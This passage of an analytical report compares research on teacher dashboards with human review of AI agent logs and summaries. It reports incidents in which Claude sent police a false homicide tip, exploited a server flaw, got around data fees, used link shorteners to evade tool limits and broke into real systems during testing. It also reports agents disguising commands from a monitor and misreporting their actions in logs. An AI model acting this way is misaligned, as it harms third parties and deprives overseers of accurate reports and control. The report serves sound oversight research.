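Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic discovered the incident. In *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, Mitchell (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered it more than two months after it happened. That would leave less than three weeks between the discovery and the call to the police.

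The failure was therefore probably at the first stage, with nobody opening the log in time. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that it monitored some high-risk evaluations closely but generally ran automated reviews afterward, on only a sample of transcripts. Even a summary might not have helped, because "Carried out example tasks on web pages" would have been accurate but as unhelpful as the summary of the deleted test.

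Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. It describes three other kinds of behaviour: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. The company considers the real-world impact minimal. As Rijo points out, it did not publish how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how often such behaviour occurs.

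In response, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches this behaviour. Anthropic says the software blocked every case in the report. It is also changing Claude's training and scanning its internal use of Claude and a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts.

Only the scanning depends on someone reading logs after the event, because blocking stops an action as it is attempted. In August Anthropic had already introduced, for some evaluations, a classifier that detects an attempt to escape the test environment, stops the action before it happens, ends the run and alerts a person. A teacher's dashboard has no equivalent, since its indicators only inform the teacher. If blocking becomes common, whether people use what logs show will matter less for faults that software can recognise, but just as much for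 other faults.

### What prompts people to look

A more serious incident went unnoticed for longer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The review found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while assembling material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs in the initial search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

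The logs of the January run had existed for about seven months when two events prompted the company to look at them. A competitor disclosed an incident, and then an outside evaluator needed the records. This resembles the ASSISTments trial, where a well-timed message got more teachers to open a report, although two events at one company are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Clio's case studies also fit the pattern, since staff looked most closely around a product launch and an election.

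It is unclear whether any operator has published how often its staff open log summaries. The 54% figure for ASSISTments exists because the platform records every visit to a report. The number of transcripts a company has scanned can't replace such a record, because software does the scanning. Neither can case studies, which describe occasions when somebody looked and found something but omit the weeks when nobody looked. A tool that displays log summaries could easily record visits as ASSISTments does.

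### The verdict on premise 2

The seven conditions that seem to help teachers use dashboards apply very differently to queues and to browsing.

| Condition for teachers | In a queue of alerts | When browsing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A well-timed prompt | Built in, because every alert is a prompt | Probably important; outside events prompted Anthropic's searches |
| Information about the reader's own class | Probably helps if the reader can also fix the fault | Probably helps for the same reason, as at CAISI |
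| More pupils than the reader can easily follow | Works the other way: more runs bring more false alarms | True of nearly every safety team, so it can't explain which ones look |
| Skill in interpreting data | Needed to tell false alarms from real faults | Needed for that, and for choosing what to ask |
| Reasons and the raw work | Probably helps; CAISI's tool pointed reviewers to the relevant messages | Probably helps |
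| Control over alerts and decisions | Partly works the other way: Anthropic is making flags harder to dismiss | Probably helps |
| Time, working software and a shared purpose | Needed to keep up, as Anthropic's environment reviews showed | Probably more important still, because nobody has to browse |

Premise 2 looks plausible for browsing. Like teachers, analysts can put browsing off indefinitely, and they seem to do it when something prompts them, when they can check the evidence and when they can act on what they find. But this conclusion rests on a few organisations' accounts of their own work and on mostly weak findings about teachers.

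The premise holds only partly for queues, as the condition about control shows. Teachers wanted to adjust the alerts and make the final decision, and they probably wouldn't have used a dashboard that didn't let them. A safety team can require its analysts to use the queue, so it can limit their discretion without the queue going unused. It may also need to limit their discretion, because a flawed environment can stay in training if an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert. Giving analysts the control that teachers wanted could therefore weaken oversight, even if it made the tool more popular.

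Safety teams could test both parts of this conclusion with methods from the classroom studies. To study browsing, they could send a reminder to a random half of their analysts and count how many in each half open the summaries. To study queues, they could insert runs with known faults among the real alerts at random times and count how many of those runs reviewers dismiss.

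## Whether dashboard use improves learning

Premise 3 is that using a display improves the outcome. In classrooms, this means that pupils learn more when their teacher has a dashboard. The three most direct studies each compared classes with and without a dashboard and tested the pupils before and after. Luna, a dashboard for planning the next lesson, produced no measurable gain. Pupils did learn more with Lumilo, smart glasses that Holstein and colleagues designed with teachers, and with the LA Cockpit, a dashboard that lets teachers send pupils feedback.

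### How much of Luna reached the pupils

Aleven and colleagues designed the Luna dashboard for Lynnette, tutoring software for equation solving. Luna shows how many pupils have mastered each skill and which errors are common, with similar details for each pupil. Five teachers planned lessons for 17 classes (300 pupils). Each teacher used Luna for some of their classes (eight in all) but not for the others (nine).

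The pupils first spent an hour with Lynnette and took a 20-minute test. Their teacher then planned and taught a 40-minute lesson that didn't use Lynnette, and the pupils took a second test. They had no other teaching on the subject between the tests, so the researchers could attribute any improvement to the lesson.

The teachers thought aloud while planning. The researchers listed every point a teacher picked up from Luna, then checked whether it reached the lesson plan and then the lesson. These are the totals for the eight classes.

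| What the point was about | Learned from Luna | Put in the plan | Taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 101 | 45 | 27 |
| The class as a whole | 57 | 19 | 14 |
| Individual pupils | 44 | 26 | 13 |
| Something pupils were doing badly | 35 | 25 | 18 |
| Something pupils were doing well | 30 | 6 | 4 |

Teachers acted on only about a quarter of the points in class, or three to four per lesson. The largest loss came at the planning stage, and some of it was sensible, since a teacher has little reason to plan around a skill the class has already mastered. Teachers planned to act on more than half of the points about individual pupils but carried out only half of those plans, perhaps because a 40-minute lesson for the whole class leaves little time for one pupil's difficulty.

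Only 14 of the 101 points surprised a teacher or contradicted what the teacher believed, and 11 of those were about individual pupils. Teachers still changed some lessons because of Luna. One dropped a topic that the class had mastered, and another grouped pupils by their progress in the tutor.

Among the 242 pupils who were present throughout, gains in test scores did not differ significantly between classes with and without Luna (p = 0.11). Although the researchers had tried to balance the groups, pupils in the classes without Luna averaged 5.48 on the first test and those in the Luna classes 4.53, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Comparing gains instead of final scores only partly corrects for this gap, because pupils who start at different levels may improve at different rates.

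This is weak evidence that dashboards don't work. Luna was a prototype, and only two of the five teachers had used an intelligent tutoring system before. The teachers had 20 minutes to plan two or three lessons, and their pupils took the second test the same day or the next, with no chance to practise what the lesson had covered. Three or four changes to one lesson would probably have a small effect at best, and a study of this size could easily miss it.

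### Lumilo in three conditions

The Lumilo glasses gave teachers information during the lesson, when they could act on it at once. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes four pilot studies, with 14 teachers and 304 pupils, that came before the main experiment. The researchers tracked how teachers divided their time between pupils, and revised the glasses until they seemed to direct teachers' attention to the pupils who most needed it.

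The experiment included 343 middle-school pupils in 18 classes, taught by eight teachers. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to one of three conditions.

| Condition | What the teacher could see |
|---|---|
| No glasses | Whatever a teacher sees when walking around the room |
| Plain glasses | The same, plus any pupil's current screen from a distance |
| Full Lumilo | All of that, plus symbols above pupils' heads and details of where each pupil was struggling |

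Pupils took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked with Lynnette for two lessons while the teacher helped, and took another 15-minute test. The researchers excluded 57 pupils who had missed at least one day, leaving 286.

Pupils learned more with full Lumilo than in either of the other conditions. The comparison with the other condition in which the teacher wore glasses is more informative, because only the analytics differed. Holstein and Aleven call this the first experiment to show that real-time analytics from an AI tutor can improve learning through the teacher.

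They also traced this effect to how teachers divided their time. Teachers with full Lumilo spent much more of their time with pupils who had scored low on the first test, although Lumilo did not use those scores. These pupils made greater gains than similar pupils in the other two conditions, while pupils who had started with high scores did about as well in all three. Without the analytics, pupils who were already ahead tended to benefit more from the tutor, and full Lumilo narrowed that gap. The teachers' visits were short, averaging about 24 seconds in the pilots, though teachers often came back to the same pupil.

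The analytics seem to have worked by redirecting help, and the average gain understates how much they helped weaker pupils. Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues (2023) later looked more closely at the first steps of this process, using a mixed-reality tool in ten classrooms to record where teachers looked, when they opened a pupil's details and whom they visited.

The size of the gain is less clear. Holstein and Aleven chart the gains but give no effect sizes. With only about six classes per condition, one unusual class could have shifted an average noticeably. Eight teachers with 18 classes cannot all have taught in all three conditions, so the comparison is partly between different teachers. All eight had taught middle-school maths for at least five years and had used AI tutors before, and less experienced teachers might have made less use of the same symbols.

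The timing of the tests probably exaggerates the benefit too. Lumilo's pupils took a short test right after two lessons, on exactly what they had been practising. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of American studies of the tutors themselves, reports an average effect of 0.46 standard deviations on tests taken right after the teaching, but only 0.16 at the end of the school year. The average was higher on tests written by researchers (0.48) than on standardised tests (0.20), though the 0.48 figure was not statistically significant. If teachers' tools follow the same pattern as tutors, the benefit would be much smaller by the end of the year.

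### The glasses without the analytics

More than half of the gain from full Lumilo also appeared in classes where the teacher wore the plain glasses, according to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site. Pupils worked harder and gamed the tutor less when they saw their teacher wearing the glasses, regardless of what the teacher could see through them.

Holstein and Aleven's account is broadly consistent with this. They attribute part of the benefit to the analytics and part to "the mere use of the glasses", but don't quantify either part. They report tests comparing full Lumilo with each of the other conditions, but no test comparing plain glasses with no glasses.

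"More than half" is therefore best read as a rough description. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils gained 10 points without glasses, 16 with plain glasses and 20 with full Lumilo. The plain glasses would account for six of the ten extra points, or 60%. If pupils with plain glasses gained 14 points instead, the share would fall to 40%, and with six classes a difference that size could easily arise by chance. The experiment supports the claim that the analytics added something, but it measures their share of the extra gain much less precisely.

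It also can't establish why the plain glasses helped. Tes' *‘Smart’ glasses for teachers help pupils learn* quotes the original research paper as saying the benefit "may be due to a motivational effect", because pupils knew the teacher was monitoring them. BOLD's *Augmented reality smart glasses to boost learning in the classroom* reports that the researchers attributed the benefit more to changes in pupils' behaviour than to changes in how teachers spent their time. The data on teachers' time fit this explanation, since teachers in plain glasses, unlike those with full Lumilo, did not shift their time towards weaker pupils.

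But the plain glasses were not switched off, as some press accounts imply. A teacher could look at any pupil's screen from across the room, and teachers had told the designers that pupils often change what they are doing when a teacher walks up. A remote view could therefore show something that a visit would hide. Teachers might have spent their time on the same pupils as before but given them better help. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a fourth condition, with glasses that showed nothing at all. (Tes describes the plain glasses as still alerting teachers to pupils who needed help. That would make them a much weaker comparison, but Holstein and Aleven state that they had no analytics.)

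Some of the gain attributed to the analytics could also have come from pupils feeling watched. A teacher with full Lumilo tends to arrive just after a pupil has stopped working or started clicking through hints. Pupils who notice this have more reason to believe they are being watched than pupils whose teacher wears the plain glasses. Comparing full and plain glasses controls for the effect of wearing the headgear, but not for this difference.

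Holstein told The Hechinger Report that the plain glasses were a "sanity test", included to keep the researchers from giving the analytics too much credit. He considered the overall result "a really big positive" because the analytics had an effect of their own. He suspected the gain from being watched would fade as the glasses lost their novelty. He also warned schools against treating the study as a reason to monitor pupils more. He would not want pupils to feel "policed" by their teacher, for the sake of a good classroom climate.

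His view that the effect would fade is a guess, because two lessons are too short a time to test it. If he is right, the part of the gain most likely to last may be the smaller part.

### The LA Cockpit

The third study, *Following the Impact Chain of the LA Cockpit* (Karademir, Borgards and colleagues, 2024), is larger in some respects and less tightly controlled. It involved 16 secondary-school teachers, 22 classes and 403 pupils, and found significantly higher knowledge gains in classes whose teachers had access to the LA Cockpit than in classes whose teachers did not.

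Like Luna's researchers, they looked at the steps between dashboard use and learning. The dashboard helped teachers identify pupils in difficulty, and teachers sent 355 feedback messages through it. Most messages were about how the pupil was approaching the work, a kind of feedback that earlier research has found effective.

This result is encouraging because it comes from ordinary school practice and shows teachers acting on what they saw. But the study was quasi-experimental. It did not assign classes to the dashboard at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The dashboard also gave teachers both information about pupils and a convenient way to write to them. Scores may have risen because teachers had better information, or simply because they gave more feedback when it was easy to send.

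The LA Cockpit study also had no equivalent of the plain glasses in Lumilo's middle condition. A pupil who receives a message about an exercise learns that the teacher has been looking at it, and may work harder for that reason alone. Lumilo's results with the plain glasses make this plausible, but they can't show how much of the LA Cockpit's gain came from it.

### A review of 38 studies

Reviews of the wider research are less encouraging than these last two studies. *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 38 studies of how dashboards affect learners and found no evidence that dashboards improve academic achievement.

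They converted results to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For achievement, they had 34 results from 22 studies.

| Size of effect on achievement | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 14 | 41% |
| Small | 12 | 35% |
| Medium | 3 | 9% |
| Large | 5 | 15% |

Most of the larger effects have explanations other than the dashboard. Two of the medium results and two of the large ones came from comparing people who used a dashboard heavily with people who used it little or not at all. Keen students tend to study more as well as look at dashboards more, so these comparisons have the same weakness as comparing ASSISTments teachers who opened their reports with those who didn't. Another large effect came from a primary-school study that compared pupils who had a dashboard and learning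 software with pupils who had pen and paper.

The third medium result deserves more weight here than Kaliisa and colleagues give it. They object that it mostly measures the effect of the teacher's help, since the dashboard alerted the teacher, who then helped the students. The objection is fair if the question is what a display does for students by itself. But a teacher dashboard is supposed to work by prompting a teacher to help, so the effect of that help is the right thing to measure for premise 3.

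Effects on participation were larger. Of nine studies that measured it, five reported medium or large effects. In one, students who saw their own activity on the course website alongside the class average and that of the most engaged students visited the site considerably more often (d = 0.82). But participation is often very close to what the dashboard displays. A student who sees a low visit count can raise it by visiting more, without learning anything extra. One study of a dashboard for teachers, with 813 learners, found a medium effect on participation in the activity but a negligible one (0.10) on how much students thought they had learned.

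The review contains less evidence about teachers than its title suggests. Of its 38 studies, 30 (78.9%) concerned displays meant only for students. Teachers might have read the displays in at most the other eight, four of which concerned displays for both students and teachers. Kaliisa and colleagues explicitly excluded dashboards for improving teaching. Lumilo is not among the 22 achievement studies, possibly because the reviewers searched for "dashboard" and "widget", while Lumilo's researchers called it an awareness tool.

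Some of the details Kaliisa and colleagues report are also unreliable. For example, they list the Luna study as a randomised controlled trial of 300 pupils with a small effect of 0.209. Luna's researchers called their study quasi-experimental, analysed 242 pupils and found no significant effect. A standard conversion of their test statistic of −1.62 (twice the statistic, divided by the square root of its 240 degrees of freedom) gives −0.209, which matches the listed effect except for the minus sign. Luna's researchers don't say whether a negative value means the classes with the dashboard did better or worse, so the effect may have been a small disadvantage for those classes.

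Luna is not the only study with a doubtful label. Kaliisa and colleagues classify the study of 813 learners as a randomised trial under achievement, as quasi-experimental in the table for participation, and as a single-group study in the accompanying text. These errors hardly affect the main conclusion, which rests on the effects being generally small and on the reviewers' own report that there was no large, properly randomised trial. But they make it unwise to use any single figure from the review without checking the original study.

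Ley, Tammets and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a partnership of teachers and intelligent learning technology*, reviewed research on technology that shows teachers its models of how pupils are learning, which is closer to Luna and Lumilo. They too start from a gap in knowledge, writing that as AI spreads in classrooms, researchers need to better understand how teachers and such technology can complement each other to produce effective teaching.

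A more decisive test is in progress. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a grant for a successor, Lumilo 2. The grant, from the US government's education research institute, is worth almost $2 million and runs until June 2027. About 60 classes will take part in pilots and two randomised experiments. The first experiment compares real-time analytics with analytics that don't update during the lesson. The second tests whether adding recommendations about whom to help and how is beneficial.

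In both experiments the comparison teachers will also use a version of the tool, so pupils in every class should feel watched to a similar degree, and any difference should come mainly from the information. But neither experiment will measure how much better Lumilo 2 is than having no tool, which is what a school deciding whether to buy it would most want to know.

### What another setting can borrow

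The classroom half of premise 3 has some support. Giving teachers better information can improve learning, at least over a few lessons, if they get it while they can still act on it. The best evidence is the Lumilo experiment, a single study of 18 classes. A small effect is the best assumption for planning, because most of the achievement results in the review were small or negligible and the studies with better results have not yet been repeated on a large scale.

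An experiment comparing two separate groups needs about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and more if the participants are grouped in classes. Few safety teams have nearly that many analysts. The studies of Luna and Lumilo reduced this problem by having the same teacher work with and without the tool. A safety team could similarly give each analyst some logs with summaries and some without.

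Part of the gain came from pupils being watched. That part depends on pupils knowing about the monitoring and caring what their teacher thinks, so it can't simply be added to the benefit expected from better information in other settings. The information helped by shifting teachers' limited time towards the pupils who needed it, not by making teachers work longer. This suggests that a display will help least when its readers already spend their time where it is needed.

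Lumilo's middle condition is also worth copying, by giving a third group of analysts the same interface with the raw logs but no summaries. This would show how much the summaries themselves contribute. If the trial only compared the tool with no tool, researchers could mistake extra effort for a benefit of the summaries, since analysts may search harder because the tool is new or because they know they are being studied.

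## Whether logs and summaries help people catch agents' errors

For agents, premise 3 means that people catch more faults when they read logs or summaries. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which already relied mainly on human evaluation. Several research groups published studies of such checking in 2026. The participants were users and developers, and nearly all of them checked single runs. The results therefore apply only indirectly to a safety team with thousands of logs.

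### A checklist for a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its standard display lists every step, with screenshots and short summaries of groups of steps.

In the first study, participants set the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended in a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to a food order when it had added only two. The participant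 read the log and believed it, and a faithful summary of that log would have repeated the mistake.

The second study tested three shorter displays of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written account with links to evidence, and a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the written account and 15 with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes a sensible plan easy to see while hiding a step that went wrong.

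For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the standard display, with a tick, question mark or cross beside each requirement and links to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements correct) with the standard display to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one.

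| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected by mistake | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time to accept a right answer | 208 seconds | 211 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

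Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either display, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. They caught errors faster with the new display, but they also became more confident, most of all when they missed an error.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy or to establish the gain in speed, for which the interval includes zero. Only the interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Even that interval was calculated as if judgements by the same person came from different people.

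The researchers also wrote the checklist by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. An automatically generated checklist could add its own mistakes. On the other hand, participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the display's benefit.

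### When the reader knows that the run failed

Summaries did better in an experiment where readers had to explain a failure. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that summarises the work of a team of agents in three layers: the overall plan, the actions within it and the individual operations. Twelve developers each diagnosed one failed run with the tool and another with a plain chronological log, with 20 minutes for each. They identified an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 with the log. Their confidence was also higher with the tool, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.42.

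The developers also agreed with one another more when they used the tool. Three people examined each run under each condition. With the tool, all three named 58% of the failures anyone reported, compared with 20% with the plain log. They may have been converging on real failures, but they may also have been repeating the tool's labels, which mark plans, actions and operations as successful or failed. Sheng and colleagues had no answer key that could settle this and instead asked the developers for evidence of each failure.

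The developers knew that the run had produced a wrong answer, while the participants in the Magentic-UI studies had to decide whether anything was wrong. This probably explains much of the difference between the results. A reader who knows that a run failed can use a summary to find the error, but a reader who doesn't know may take a tidy summary as a sign that nothing went wrong. Summaries may therefore help a safety team more when it is investigating a known incident than when it is browsing ordinary runs.

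### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when nothing warns them of a fault. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a mistake that the required tests exposed, and in two it left a "silent defect" that passed those tests. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, so they checked its work directly rather than through a log summary.

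The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight.

| Kind | Meaning | How the study measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Their own ratings of confidence and thoroughness |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to find or weigh evidence beyond the agent's first output | Reading code, running tests, rereading the requirements, questioning the agent |
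| Effective | Whether the checking dealt with the fault | Whether they fixed the planted defect |

One task shows how the second can occur without the third. The agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

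There were 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. The table sets the progress of the checking beside the stages of dashboard use.

| How far the checking got | Tasks | Nearest stage for a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required tests | 65 | Opening the report |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 | None |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | None |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | Understanding |
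| The participant fixed it | 26 | Deciding and acting |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, making 28 in all, or 39%.

The largest loss came between the first two rows, where people had started checking but had not worked out what to check. Teachers with a dashboard mostly avoid having to work this out because the designers have already chosen the indicators. In the Luna study, the largest loss came later, at the planning stage, whereas the participants here fixed most of the defects they recognised. Research on getting teachers to act on a dashboard may therefore address less of the problem with agents. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could highlight requirements nobody has tested, which would help people work out what to check.

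The study also gives strong reasons not to measure oversight by activity or confidence. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants did the tasks in two rounds and saw their results after the first. Between rounds, the share of silent-defect tasks with some extra checking hardly changed, from 92% to 91%, but the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Counting checks alone would not have shown this improvement, just as counting opened reports can fail to show a change in teaching.

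Some other signs were more useful. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on average, for the one they caught. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative. Successful checkers also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A system that rewarded constant activity could discourage these pauses. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

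All these figures depend on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed one defect in 75% of cases and another in only 8%, so the overall 39% is not a general rate at which people catch agents' mistakes.

### Shortcuts that developers describe

A laboratory task may make people check more or less carefully than they do at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked for the same company as the researchers. The findings describe what developers say they do, because the researchers did not observe them at work.

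The developers began overseeing the agent before it ran, by restricting what it could do and agreeing on a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They mainly reviewed the finished code, which they found tiring because somebody else's code takes longer to understand. They also felt they had to reread everything whenever the agent fixed something, since it might have changed other parts.

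Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts among developers, who treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. The experiments show how the first two can fail. Participants with the flowchart accepted wrong answers because the plan seemed sensible, and every silent defect passed the required tests.

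The fourth shortcut can look like careful work. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Reviewing every line is plenty of behavioural oversight, but a reader who barely knows the language may not recognise a mistake in the code.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the shortcuts are necessary because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Some developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher, for instance by reading every line of code for a larger system but letting agents run freely on prototypes. This is reasonable for building software but suits a safety team less well, because the team is partly looking for agents that depart from their stated plans. OpenAI's monitor has caught agents disguising commands, which would be hard to detect by reading their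 plans.

### The load on people who approve

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new data. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each proposed action is safe, keeping track of a plan with many steps and anticipating what could go wrong. After many routine requests for approval, the person stops reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Because the agent does the work, the person also gets less practice at it and gradually loses the skill needed to spot mistakes.

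The last step of the argument is that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work in training, approvals from tired users will reward agents for producing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make careless approval more likely, which further rewards the same behavior.

The part about attention fits the experiments well, but the evidence that using agents erodes skill is weaker. Skill clearly matters, since in the Python study beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But frequent users of agents did no worse than infrequent users. That comparison doesn't show that skill declines with use, though it can't rule out a slow decline in each person. The training cycle is a plausible hypothesis that the paper doesn't test.

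Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often while a long plan is under way. They partly accept another objection, that better displays will solve the problem, but point out that no display can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

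Analysts who read finished logs don't have to approve anything, so that part of the burden falls mostly on users. But a version of the training cycle could still affect a safety team. If the team adjusted its monitor to raise fewer alerts of the kinds analysts dismissed, hasty dismissals would make the monitor less likely to flag real faults. This could happen without bad faith, since Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct alerts about training environments.

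The paper's most useful proposal for a safety team is to plant known errors, called canaries, in the agent's output and give reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. Unlike review times and approval rates, which measure only reviewers' behaviour, canaries measure how effective their oversight is. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on the measure rather than oversee the agent well.

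### Reading thousands of runs

No published trial seems to have measured how many faults, planted or not, safety analysts catch when given summaries of thousands of runs. Companies may have run such trials privately.

The nearest published work is the evaluation of Hodoscope, the tool that compares groups of logs. The evaluation covered more than 63,000 actions in three sets of logs. Zhong and colleagues needed less than ten minutes of reading for each discovery and opened at most 12 actions. But they were testing their own tool, with no outside participants. They estimated that it reduces reviewing effort by a factor of 6 to 23, using a program that counted the actions before the first one that matched a strict rule for cheating. This estimate assumes that a reader will recognise cheating on sight. But in the Python study, participants failed to recognise the defect in five of the 35 tasks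 where they had produced evidence that exposed it.

Zhong and colleagues also tested what the summaries contributed by having the software rank the raw text of the actions instead. In one set of logs, the first case of cheating fell from about third place to about 31st, which was no better than random order. In the other two sets, it fell from first to third and from fourth to eighth. Summaries can therefore improve the order in which people read logs, at least when the fault is concentrated in one group of them. Lumilo helped pupils in a similar way, by directing teachers' time to those who most needed it. The experiments on single runs could not detect this benefit, because participants did not choose which runs to read.

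*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for which researchers each reviewed 100 chat transcripts by hand, reports that reviewing even one transcript thoroughly can take extensive research and "is often feasible only with AI assistance". A fair trial should therefore compare summaries with the partial reading that analysts would otherwise manage.

It should also make faults rare. In the final Magentic-UI study half the answers were wrong, and in the Python study the agent made a mistake in four of the six tasks. Analysts see far fewer faults, which may make them less alert. Participants in the Python study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but a safety team may read hundreds of harmless runs between faults.

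### The verdict on premise 3

Nobody has yet shown that summaries help people catch more faults in agents' work. The evidence for teacher dashboards is stronger, because pupils learned more in one randomised experiment. The closest test of whether summaries help people catch agents' faults was too small to rule out a benefit, with only 12 people and 24 wrong answers per display.

Summaries are most likely to help people catch agents' errors when a team uses them to choose which runs to open. Analytics helped in the classroom in this way, and Hodoscope's results also suggest it. Summaries are least likely to help when an analyst uses one to decide whether a particular run is sound. They may not save much time there either, because participants with the new Magentic-UI display were faster at catching wrong answers but no faster at accepting right ones, and nearly all the runs a safety team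 reads are harmless.

Summaries could still be useful if they let a team reach the same reliability with less reading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A safety team could compare summaries with raw logs in the same way, by setting the share of planted faults that its analysts must catch and measuring how many hours of reading each method takes.

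## Instructors who supervise AI tutors

The log of a session with an AI tutor records both the student and the tutor. Teachers can learn from it what the student has misunderstood and how the tutor behaved, for instance whether it gave away the answer. The readers are teachers, as in the dashboard research, but the log contains a language model's free text, and a second model often summarises it, as with agent logs.

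Teachers seem to want dashboards for classroom chatbots mainly for what they show about students. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), teachers discussing such dashboards wanted to see which students were ahead, behind or struggling. To catch the chatbot's mistakes, teachers need other information, and few of the systems that researchers have tried out provide it.

### The Kyushu dashboard

*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes MRDash, a prototype from Kyushu University in Japan. Students on a programming course ask one model for help. When the session ends, a second model reads the dialogue and writes a report for the instructor. The report sorts the student's prompts into planning, monitoring (which includes debugging) and optimisation, and describes what the student was trying to do and where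 they had difficulty. It also lists possible risks, such as relying on direct answers, and suggests a follow-up. The instructor sees the report but not the chat. As in Clio, a filter removes sensitive details.

Four instructors and two students helped set the design goals. They worried that reading every chat would take too long, and that students would ask fewer candid questions if they expected an instructor to read them. Instructors might also struggle to tell productive use of the AI from over-reliance, even with the data.

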